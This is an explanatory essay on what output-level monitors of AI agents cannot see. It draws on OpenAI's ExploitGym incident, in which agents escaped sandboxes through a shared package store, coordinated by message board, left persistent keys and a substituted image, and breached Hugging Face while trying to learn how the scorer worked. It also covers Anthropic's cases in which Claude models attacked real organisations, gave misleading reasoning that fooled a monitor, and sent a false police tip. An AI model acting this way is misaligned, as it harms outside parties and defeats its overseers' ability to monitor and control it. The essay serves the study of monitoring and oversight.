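# What Output-Level Monitors Cannot Observe About an AI Agent's Effects

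## Outputs, effects and what a monitor is given to see

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools such as a command shell, a browser, a payment interface or a company's database. A chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it, but an agent can change files, move money or send e-mail itself, so developers and their customers now monitor agents as they work. In most of this monitoring, a person, or more often a second model, reads the agent's output (replies, tool commands and written reasoning) and decides whether it looks acceptable.

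An output is anything the model produces that someone can inspect. An effect is a change in the world outside the model that its outputs cause, immediately or later. A session here means one continuous run of an agent with its own context, and its transcript is the stored record of prompts, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. An output-level monitor judges a single output or the transcript of one session, without other evidence of what followed. An effect-level monitor uses evidence from the affected systems or people, such as network records, database contents or complaints. Harm depends on effects, so anyone who relies on an output-level monitor has to infer those effects from the text.

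### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software around the model, often called the harness, assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final message for the user or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model returns a message with no tool call.

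Bolin points out that a coding agent's main product is often the code it has written or edited on the user's machine. The final message only reports on that work. A transcript contains both the message and the commands, but very little of what the commands acted on. After a delete command, it records the text the database returned, perhaps a count of rows. It includes the deleted rows only if the agent printed them, and it never records what anyone needed them for.

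### Where a monitor can stand

Suppose a company tells an agent to delete the records of inactive customers. The agent finds a column of last login dates and treats anyone who has not logged in for two years as inactive. It deletes the records of 6,200 customers out of 50,000 and reports success. But 410 of those customers order by telephone and have never had a reason to log in. A month later, some of them call to reorder, and the sales staff cannot find their accounts.

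| Position of the monitor | Evidence available there | What it reveals about the faulty deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Final reply | A message that 6,200 inactive records are gone | A finished task; perhaps a number that strikes someone as high |
| Tool call | The delete command and its date condition | That a mass deletion is about to run, and by what test |
| Reasoning | The agent's written plan | The assumption that no login means no activity, if the agent wrote it down; no ill intent |
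| Whole session | Request, queries, results, deletion and reply together | That the agent never looked at the table of orders |
| Many sessions | Transcripts of other runs | The same faulty test elsewhere, if other agents have used it |
| Host and network | Programs started, files written, connections made | An authorised program sent a command to the database |
| State of the affected system | The database before and after | That 410 of the missing customers placed recent orders |
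| Later outcome | Failed orders and complaints | The loss itself, a month late |

A reader of the tool call who happens to know about the telephone customers can stop the deletion, but the command does not contain that information. It is in the orders table, and the sales staff know it. Comparing the states does not depend on the reader already knowing this. A list of deleted records with recent orders takes minutes to produce, and the company could even run the comparison before the deletion, provided someone thought of it.

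Real monitors often receive less than the table suggests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that checks tool calls. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode a second model approves or blocks its actions in place of the user. This classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic's engineers strip out the agent's prose so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision. They also strip out tool results, because a web page or file may contain instructions that an attacker planted there. As a result, when an agent acts on a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a query or made it up, a limitation Anthropic openly accepts. In the customer case, the classifier would receive the delete command without the number of rows it would affect. Some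 actions, including file reads and edits inside the project folder, never reach the classifier.

One entry in Anthropic's incident log resembles the invented customer-deletion task. A user asked for a clean-up of old branches (parallel versions of the code), and the agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match them and issued a delete command. Anthropic intends auto mode to block this, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only local copies. The customer deletion is harder to catch because the user did ask for customer records to be deleted. A check for danger and a check for consent can both give the right answer and still miss an error about what "inactive" means.

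By August 2026 Anthropic had started giving the classifier some facts about state. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the classifier receives the current status of a code repository before a command that could discard unsaved work. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, since the same upload can be routine in one place and a leak in another. These facts help the classifier judge effects as well as text, but they cover only the kinds of state that the builders thought to look up, which are unlikely to include a customer's ordering habits.

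Different parties also hold different parts of the evidence. The developer of the model may have the transcripts, the company has the database, and the telephone customers are the first to know that something is wrong. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work that found developers, hosts and providers each have only partial information about a system in use.

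### Four ways an effect escapes

The customer deletion passes inspection because its effect comes after the output. The same transcript would show a job done well at a company without telephone customers, so even a careful reader could not tell the two cases apart from the transcript alone.

Harm can also build up over many actions, none of which is worth stopping on its own. If the agent deletes a hundred records a night, each batch below the size at which the company asks for approval, the same 6,200 are gone after two months. Dividing the work among agents creates a similar difficulty. When one agent hands a task to another, the instruction appears in the second agent's session where a user's message would, so everything the second agent does looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier at the handover, and again when the results come back.

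An agent can also release information through channels that the monitor does not cover. Suppose the agent saves a copy of the records before deleting them, in a storage folder that anyone with the link can open. The command looks like good practice. If strangers download the copy, the evidence is in the storage provider's access log, which is not part of the transcript. Information can also leave through a side channel, which is a route other than a system's intended output, such as the timing or size of its messages. A monitor that reads every word of the output may still miss information sent this way.

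The effect may also be a change to files, databases, accounts or permissions that remains after the agent has finished. For example, the agent might need a database role with wider powers to run the deletion, obtain one, and leave it in place. This harms nobody at first, but weeks later another agent might make an ordinary mistake while using that role, and its transcript would show a permitted command.

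One incident can combine several of these. The customer deletion, for example, changes state and causes harm only later. Closer reading solves only part of the problem, because theorists have proved that no finite record of behaviour can settle certain questions about a system.

### What reading outputs does well

A company that can run only one monitor should probably still put it at the tool call, the last point at which the records exist. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and research groups, lists deleting or overwriting data among agents' irreversible actions, along with making payments and sending messages. Because these actions are irreversible, it argues for detecting failures while the agent is still working. A complaint a month later comes too late to prevent the damage, though it can prompt an apology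 or a restored backup.

Reading outputs is also fairly cheap. The text already passes through the developer's or the customer's systems, whereas an effect-level monitor needs access to every system the agent might touch. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI paper on the subject, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues worried that a monitor built on the same model as the agent could double the running cost, or more than double it if the monitor also wrote out its reasoning. Anthropic's design avoids most of that expense. A fast first stage outputs only yes or no, and a second stage reasons at length about the few actions the first flags. By August 2026, Anthropic said the monitor added a small number of tokens (the units of text that models process) per tool call, and it had stopped charging its subscribers for them.

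Human approval of each command, the obvious alternative, stopped far fewer dangerous commands than the classifier did in a test by Anthropic. The company had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session and replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 143 times (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers also tired, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more requests. However, these commands looked dangerous on their face, unlike the customer deletion.

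A monitor's recall is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. In the test that Anthropic published with its design, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees, which is its false-positive rate. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, so its recall was 83%. Improving one figure usually worsens the other. The fast first stage alone missed only 6.6% of the harmful actions, but it would have blocked 8.5% of the ordinary calls.

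Recall can be measured only against cases that somebody knows were harmful. Anthropic drew its 52 cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so a person had already noticed each one. The customer deletion would have counted as an ordinary call on the day it happened. Its label delay, the time between an action and reliable knowledge of whether it was harmful, is a month, and during that month a monitor that let it through is scored as correct. The same limit applies to OpenAI's review of its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reported that the review covered tens of millions of sessions in five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from deliberate tests. It also reported that the review flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is a good result but covers only problems that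 employees could recognise.

Outputs are hard to replace as evidence of intent. A database log has the same entry for a correct deletion, a mistaken one and an attempt to destroy evidence, but the agent's written reasoning may show which it was. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs of an intent to misbehave, while acknowledging that some misbehaviour will go undetected. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to reasoning outperform monitors of actions alone in practical settings.

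Anthropic's classifier did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. This seems to count against giving a monitor more information, but an overeager agent is trying to help, and its explanations are sincere and persuasive. Anthropic regards checks on actions and checks on reasoning as complementary, because the first can catch a model that conceals its reasons and the second can catch a model whose actions look harmless. Neither check catches the customer deletion, where the reasoning was innocent and the action was authorised. The case is not exotic, as the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, lists mistakes among the things a monitor may need to detect.

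The question is more urgent now because visible reasoning is becoming weaker evidence. AISI's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported from tests of new models that many properties that let a monitor catch an agent are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Meanwhile, agents are taking on longer tasks with less supervision, and in July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

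## The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

The agents were being tested on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that OpenAI uses to measure how well its models can attack software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to retrieve a secret string called the flag. Every agent worked in its own sandbox, a virtual computer that was supposed to be sealed off from the internet and from the other agents. But all the sandboxes could reach Artifactory, a shared package store from which the agents installed the software they needed.

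In July 2026, agents got out through that store and broke into Hugging Face without any person telling them to. OpenAI later invited METR and Redwood Research, two non-profit groups that study risks from AI models, to examine what the agents had done. Their investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files through the store, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use. According to OpenAI's own technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, the servers that process the datasets people upload. They also downloaded four private code repositories and a limited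 amount of internal data.

### From a stray file to an outage

OpenAI's narrative begins on May 8, when an agent in a training run could not open the online documents it needed for a spreadsheet task. While looking for a way to reach them, it left a file in the package store, but the file did nothing. (A table at the end of the same report dates the first such file to April 20.) On May 12 another agent, which was missing a protein database, used the store on purpose and left a note asking any agent that had the file to upload it. The next day other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. They needed no special access because OpenAI had given them all the same credentials for the store.

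By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the store, partly with the help of one another's notes. Around then, an internal OpenAI team noticed both an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. OpenAI does not say whether the team was reading transcripts or system logs. The people who led the response in July did not know about the board, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary OpenAI published alongside the technical report.

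On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the store and created accounts for themselves. The next day, a security tool flagged a port sweep, in which a program contacts many machines on a network to see which respond. Responders traced the sweep to ExploitGym and worked out that agents were using the store to exchange messages and to move across the network. They had a nearly full diagnosis two weeks before the intrusion at Hugging Face, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

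The store crashed late on July 4 because agents had put too much traffic through it. An alert on July 5 brought in incident responders, who found an unauthorised account, unfamiliar repositories and add-ons that could run commands. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials, reported the flaw to the store's developer and brought up a clean copy on July 6. The tests resumed on July 7.

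The rebuild erased the message board by chance. The leaders of the response did not know that the board existed or why it mattered, although other responders had identified one eight days earlier. The repairs suggest that the leaders treated the incident as a break-in to one server. Nobody seems to have asked why agents in separate tests were communicating with each other.

### The intrusion and its discovery

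By the evening of July 8 the agents were back on the internet and had a new message board, this time in the names of folders in the store. Many of them had tasks that could not be solved. No OpenAI model had ever succeeded at 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that came up on the board were from this group. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags by a route the test's designers did not intend. But they had read the benchmark's paper and expected the scoring program to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. They therefore tried to learn how the scorer worked, and thought Hugging Face might hold clues. The intrusion gained them nothing, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check transcripts and they could have submitted their flags on the first night.

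On July 10 an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early on July 11 agents obtained private configuration data from a production worker, and that afternoon an agent ran its first command on a worker. Less than 13 hours later agents had administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's clusters (groups of servers managed together). A large share of the agents stopped running early on July 12, for reasons the investigators could not determine. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13.

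Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, most of which had failed. Anyone judging the actions one at a time would mostly have seen failures, even though the few successful ones together gave the agents access.

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion from its own telemetry, the records that its systems keep of programs, logins and connections. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses a language model to sort security signals from everyday noise, and that several signals together exposed the attack. The company then ran AI agents over more than 17,000 logged events and had a timeline within hours. It had first tried commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.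 Hugging Face instead used a model it could run on its own machines. The safeguards made the opposite error from the one in the customer deletion case, but the difficulty was the same, because the same text has a different effect when it is sent for a different purpose.

Hugging Face could not tell from its logs who had carried out the attack. In its public notice of July 16, it said the model behind the attack was still unknown. OpenAI read the notice and contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its data had been affected. At that point, OpenAI had the transcripts of the attack.

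Three days after the notice, at 12:03 UTC on July 19, OpenAI's security tool reported unusual identity calls (requests about an account's identity and permissions) from accounts belonging to the package store. Agents were by then working their way into OpenAI's own research systems. Responders began to stop the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool's sensors.

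The attribution came almost by accident. On July 20, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account where agents had been keeping files, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own clean-up. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies this reply as the moment OpenAI realised that the two companies had been investigating the same incident. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package store and the same storage account.

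| Date | Signal | Origin | Who had it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent on the message board; disallowed internet access | OpenAI does not say | An internal team at OpenAI | The July leaders remained unaware of the board |
| June 27 | Port sweep | Network monitoring | OpenAI's on-call responders | They identified the board and let the run continue |
| July 4 to 5 | The store fails | Service monitoring | OpenAI's incident responders | A rebuild; tests resumed on July 7 |
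| By July 13 | Several anomalies at once | Security telemetry | Hugging Face | It cut off access |
| July 16 | Public notice | The victim | Anyone who read it | OpenAI asked about its own data |
| July 19 | Unusual identity calls | Account monitoring | OpenAI's responders | They stopped the runs |
| July 20 | Credentials that both firms had found | Stored files and revocation records | Both companies | Attribution |

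Only the sighting in May may have come from somebody reading an agent's output. The rest came from networks, services, accounts and the victim. This is weak evidence against reading transcripts, since nobody was reading them for most of the period. It also does little to show that system monitoring is reliable, because two of the early signals depended on the agents being noisy. A group that scanned less and wrote fewer messages might not have brought the store down.

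### How one store joined separate sessions

OpenAI meant these sessions to be isolated from each other, and if they had been, a monitor that read them one by one would have missed little. But the package store kept what agents wrote to it, so one agent could leave a message and finish its run, and another could list the store's contents an hour later and act on the message. The second agent's transcript would contain the message, but not who wrote it or how the writer got the information.

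Some of the actions look quite different depending on how much of this history a reader knows. On the evening of July 11, an agent opened four files in a public Hugging Face dataset, which looks like a routine download on its own. The files contained output from the compromised workers. Other agents had put them there, and the agent that opened them never interacted with the workers itself.

The agents also used the board to divide up the work. The agent that started the main board passed its notes to a second one, which had the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent then sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that 9 had received work from this coordinator, often through intermediaries. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute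 deadline. The hesitant agent then wrote "GO authorization arrived!" and carried on.

Anthropic checks for this kind of borrowed authority by running its classifier when one agent hands a task to another. This works when the developer has built the handover. In this case, the agents improvised the handover using folder names, so a designer would not have thought to put a check there.

An agent's effects could continue after its session ended. At least one agent left a script that reported back to the message board after the agent had submitted its answer and could no longer act. When OpenAI wiped the board on July 6, it deleted the messages but did not change the research model's tendency to collaborate this way. The model had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and OpenAI found that training had rewarded some improvised collaboration of this sort. OpenAI thinks this probably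 made the model quicker to think of using a message board. Once the tests restarted, the agents had a new board within a day.

The clearest example of agents affecting later ones through files they left behind came on July 19. Agents running on a different internal model, in a separate evaluation, found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a readable part of the store, and used them to regain administrator access. According to OpenAI, they could issue themselves new credentials as needed, so they did not have to keep a program running there. A search for active intruders could therefore have found nothing while the files remained in the cache. Shutting down the first model would not have helped either, because another model could use the same material.

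On July 20, responders disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages, deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, and shut down six containers that agents had started.

### A substituted image that nobody fetched

One of the changes to OpenAI's systems had no effect, as far as anyone can tell. Starting on July 9, an agent worked to alter the store's cache, its local collection of ready copies, so that the name of a trusted container image led to a version the agents controlled. A container image is a packaged program with everything it needs to run. The agent was trying to get its assigned target to load the altered copy, which would have let the agent complete its task.

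OpenAI later confirmed that the substitution had succeeded but found no evidence that any job had fetched the altered image. If its evaluation system had started or restarted a target that used this image, the system could have pulled the altered copy under the usual name and run it automatically. Wijk and colleagues describe agents trying to trigger a fetch, in what seems to be the same project, but never saw them succeed.

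Suppose another job had fetched the altered image a week later. The transcript of the agent that made the change would contain a suspicious action but no damage. The job that suffered the damage would have done nothing suspicious, because jobs are supposed to request trusted images by name. The network log would contain an ordinary internal download. A reviewer would have to connect two records, made a week apart, that have only a cache entry in common. Comparing the cached image with the publisher's original would have exposed the change at any time after it was made, even if no job ever used the image.

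The label delay was a month in the customer deletion, but it has no upper limit for a dormant change like this one. The case could be counted as harmless even though harm was avoided only because no job happened to request the image. In similar cases, the effects depended on who next used what the agents had obtained or created. On July 9 agents obtained access tokens for the store that were valid for a year, and on July 19 they created public entry points that may have exposed some of OpenAI's internal systems to internet traffic.

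### Would the usual safeguards have caught it?

One could object that this incident has little to do with the limits of reading outputs, because OpenAI had switched its monitors off. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement on the incident that it had deliberately left out its deployment safeguards because the evaluation was meant to measure the models' maximum capabilities. It later tested one of those safeguards, auto-review, on a set of transcripts from the incident. Auto-review is a second model that checks tool calls requiring extra permissions before they run. OpenAI reports that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every transcript tested. The company also says that its current monitor of written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

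One of the agents wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found that many agents acknowledged the attack was outside their task, but very few held back because of it. Where the agents wrote down what they were about to do, a monitor reading their reasoning could have raised an alarm about the attack itself without Hugging Face's logs, but OpenAI had no such monitor.

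Still, OpenAI's figures are retrospective. It improved its reasoning monitor's recall for these particular behaviours after learning about them, and it calls the auto-review results preliminary. It gives no false-positive rate for either test. False positives matter more than usual on ExploitGym because every agent there is supposed to be writing attacks. OpenAI says its production filters for dangerous cybersecurity work would have flagged the agents' output on this benchmark as unsafe, but they would presumably have flagged the honest attempts too. With tens of thousands of agents running, flagging all of them would not help anyone find the 700 that were attacking a real company. Auto-review is a better candidate because it checks whether an action is acceptable in context rather than simply reacting to attack code.

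A lack of alarms was only part of the problem. Staff saw the message board in May. In June the responders understood what the agents were using the store for, and let them continue. In July they found that agents had taken over the store as administrators, and testing restarted two days later. These people had already seen the evidence, so one more alert under the same rules might not have changed the outcome. OpenAI concedes in its summary that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but uses "could have" in the technical report published the same day.

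Some of the incident's effects were beyond what any output monitor could observe, though fewer than the incident's scale might suggest. A monitor reading the July 13 transcripts could have flagged the writing of the leftover key or the altered image as suspicious. It could not have determined that a different model would pick up the key six days later, or whether some job would request the image. Someone had to look in the store to learn what had happened to either one.

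The links between sessions are a less clear-cut case. A reader of one transcript could not see them, but someone with all the transcripts and a copy of the store could largely reconstruct them. The outside investigators did so, at considerable expense.

### What the outside investigators could establish

The investigation by METR and Redwood began as a two-day visit and grew to six days over three visits. During the first two visits, the investigators had a copy of the message board and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took a random sample of messages, picked out the 15 about the Hugging Face attack, and looked for the agents that had written them. They found the agents behind only three (OpenAI later found six), and most of the activity was missing from their transcripts.

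OpenAI then supplied a larger set, chosen by a plain search for the board's location in the store, which brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators repeated the test with 100 messages, and this time they found the exact action behind 93 of them and a likely source for six more. No matter how closely they read the original 285 transcripts, they could not have learned how many others there were. They needed the store, which held traces of every agent that had posted there.

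There was too much material for anyone to read in six days, and many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using around $400,000 in credits from OpenAI. They reported that one analysis agent overlooked a large amount of data and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. A third summarised an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the innocent-looking description submitted with it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but said they could not rule it out.

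Some of the transcripts were not fully reliable, which is a reason to keep such records where an agent cannot reach them. The investigators had a similar worry about the message board, because by the time OpenAI copied it on July 20, agents had gained enough control over the surrounding systems that they could have altered it. The investigators found no successful deletion and thought one unlikely.

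The transcripts gave the investigators evidence of the agents' aims that no server log contained. OpenAI's first statement had described the models as hunting for the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that about 60 were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30 were looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The investigators did not have time to check this classification closely, so the proportions are rough. Hugging Face had a detailed log of what the attackers did, but had been unable to identify the model or determine its aim.

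OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, so the investigators did not examine the sightings in May or the events of July 19. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the claim about auto-review and the day's warning rests on OpenAI's word. They could not query the main research model or search OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from what they published. They also did not try to determine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

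### What OpenAI has changed

By late August OpenAI required monitoring of written reasoning in every training run and evaluation where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For models in the class of Astra, its next generation, the rule covers all work with tools. The monitors examine reasoning, tool calls and sequences of activity, and a serious alert pages staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert of the most severe kind is false. On June 27 the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. The new rule reverses that default for the most severe alerts, but it is hard to say whether a port sweep would have counted as one. OpenAI also plans to make unauthorised coordination between runs a trigger for escalation, which might have caught the message board regardless of what the agents were using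 it for.

Besides using transcripts, OpenAI is adding common monitoring of accounts and networks across its research systems, more sensors on individual machines, and decoys that raise an alarm when accessed. It is also isolating or replacing the shared services that sandboxes can reach. These measures should make it harder for one run to pass material to another and increase the chance that someone notices an attempt.

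The published plan does not include routine inspection of what finished runs leave behind in the services that remain. Someone could have found the key material used on July 19 and the altered image there, but only by searching without an alert to prompt the search, as Anthropic did in its own records after this incident.

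## Anthropic's search for harms it had not noticed

Anthropic began searching its own records on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, to check whether its Claude models had also reached the internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed. Nobody had complained, but by the next day Anthropic had found three incidents. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) put the total at six runs, out of 141,006 in which a model could have got online. In those six runs, the earliest in April, Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations.

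The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, similar to the tasks in ExploitGym but set in the network of a made-up company. Irregular, an outside firm, built the environment. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between the two firms. The prompt did not limit where the model could look for the flag.

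### Real companies in a fictional exercise

Trying a common password on one of Irregular's practice servers harms nobody and may earn the model a good score. Trying it on a real company's server is a break-in. The command is the same in both cases, and the reply can be too, because people who build these exercises add realistic details on purpose. To tell the cases apart, a monitor has to know where the connection ended, and that depends on how somebody configured a network. (In theoretical terms, the two histories are indistinguishable to anyone who has only the record.)

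In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 found the real company's website in four runs and attacked it each time. In the most aggressive run, the model spent about 1,800 actions on the intended target before switching to the real site, where it downloaded users' e-mail addresses, deleted an account and copied chat histories. In its reasoning, the model described the site as real, but it assumed that a system with the right name, reachable from the exercise network, must be part of the task. Anthropic later paused copies of the run and asked the model what the system was. On average, the model put a 47% probability on it belonging to a real company that was taking part by arrangement with the organisers. Such arrangements are possible, so a monitor would have needed to know whether Irregular had one with this company.

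During an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not yet exist on PyPI, the public registry. The model uploaded a malicious package under that name, expecting the company's machines to install it. Instead, 15 outside systems installed it in about an hour. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security vendors that routinely scan new packages for malware. One vendor's scanner leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter the vendor's live database. Anyone reading the upload command could have recognized it as dangerous, but could not have identified the victim, because that depended on who installed the package.

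The Mythos 5 transcript contained plenty of evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic showed each tool result on its own to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies classified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, clear acknowledgments of such evidence appeared in the model's reasoning only three times, at about 1% of its actions. The 79% figure is weaker evidence if the model would often give the same answer about a well-made simulation. Even so, a reader who was not trying to finish the task would have had reason to check whether the connection was real.

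In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application through basic flaws. It stopped after finding that the compromised machine was in a cloud account unrelated to the exercise and concluding that the target was real. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped in only about 5% of the attempts.

### What the models said they believed

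In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the test setup was mainly at fault, not the models' dispositions. It relied on the models' written reasoning, in which they often called the internet a simulation. On September 9 it withdrew that interpretation, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based on what Claude had said.

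Anthropic changed its mind largely because of experiments in which it edited the Mythos 5 transcript and let the model continue from there. The researchers added signs that the network was real just before the point where the model committed to the PyPI plan. The model's reasoning then acknowledged that the target might be real in about 88% of continuations, up from about 11%. But the model went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45% of cases. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been driving the attack, this much extra doubt should have made the model go ahead less often. A line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet did stop the model from uploading the package by its original route.

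The model's answers about its beliefs also varied with how Anthropic asked. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary follow-up question, and in 27% when the question described the answer as a private note. Anthropic found no evidence that the model knew its reasoning was misleading, and attributes the behavior to biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The experiments are limited because edited transcripts are slightly artificial and other models graded most of the answers. But they are better evidence than the model's own account, which was all Anthropic had in July.

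A monitor can make the same mistake as the July report. When Anthropic ran its new monitor of written reasoning over the old transcripts, it missed the Mythos 5 attack because it treated as true the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated and nobody was getting hurt. The auto-mode classifier, which never receives the agent's prose, would have blocked two of the three incidents. Anthropic also reports that its new live monitors catch this behaviour reliably, though, like OpenAI, it tested them in hindsight.

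A false statement in the prompt about internet access may have contributed to all this, but similar behaviour occurred in AISI's own capture-the-flag testing, where the institute had deliberately turned internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took actions outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, and that these actions affected real people and organisations.

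### The fourth incident and 481 million transcripts

In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to investigate, Anthropic found a batch that its July review had missed, in which models also had internet access. The July review had used AI agents to search for relevant transcripts because there were so many and Anthropic wanted to disclose quickly. The new batch contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

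That model had accidentally given its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the exercise impossible. It tried to abort the task, but a fault in the harness stopped the command from working, and it tried to give up seven more times during the run. Between those attempts, it found a third party's machine, obtained administrator access with a password stored there, and read one person's private information. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* notes that the session ended only when the model used up its computing budget. A program that counted failed attempts to quit could have raised an alarm in January without having to determine whether the target was real.

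The transcript of the fourth incident was not among those reviewed in July, so a more careful reading would not have found it. Anthropic therefore widened the set to about 481 million transcripts, including many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of agents working under other agents. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, that showed such signs. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

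A search like this is good at establishing that something happened, because investigators can contact the organisation named in a transcript and compare records. It is weaker evidence that nothing else happened. Finding all four known cases again is only a small test of recall. A search that catches half of such cases would still find all four about one time in sixteen, if it caught each one independently. The four cases also resemble one another, since they all came from exercises built by the same firm, so finding them is little evidence that the search would catch a harmful purchase or a misleading e-mail.

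Each stage could also miss cases. The first stage would drop a transcript if the agent had reached the internet through a tool that left no address in the text. The second-stage reviewer was itself a Claude model, and Anthropic had already seen one monitor accept Mythos 5's account of its surroundings. The volume of transcripts also limits how cautious the reviewer can be. If it wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the transcripts it read, staff would have about 9,200 false alarms to check, while the four known incidents came from seven runs. Even a perfect review of all 481 million transcripts would not show what happened to stolen data after a session ended.

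*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, an article in The Next Web, draws the lesson for regulators that a company's duty to report an incident begins when it knows about the incident. Few developers could afford a search of this size. Anthropic searched voluntarily and got bad publicity for what it found. A company that had kept fewer transcripts or never searched them would have had less to report.

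### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On September 28, less than three weeks after publishing the results of the large search, Anthropic discovered a quite different case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent Philadelphia police a false homicide tip. The model had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. On July 18 it landed on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information about unsolved killings, and wrote that it might have information and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It had seen nobody, and according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the site did not describe a perpetrator.

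ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the instructions from Anthropic's report. The instructions barred the model from logging in, opening accounts, giving out personal data, buying anything or making destructive submissions, but did not forbid sending a form. A monitor that checked the agent's actions against this list would probably have passed the tip. Filling in forms is a large part of what people do on webpages, so one more submission would hardly stand out in a test of example tasks. To object to the tip, a reader had to notice what the form was for and that the witness did not exist.

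The same report from Anthropic includes an easier case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a model that submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. A simple rule against pressing the submit button would have been enough in that case.

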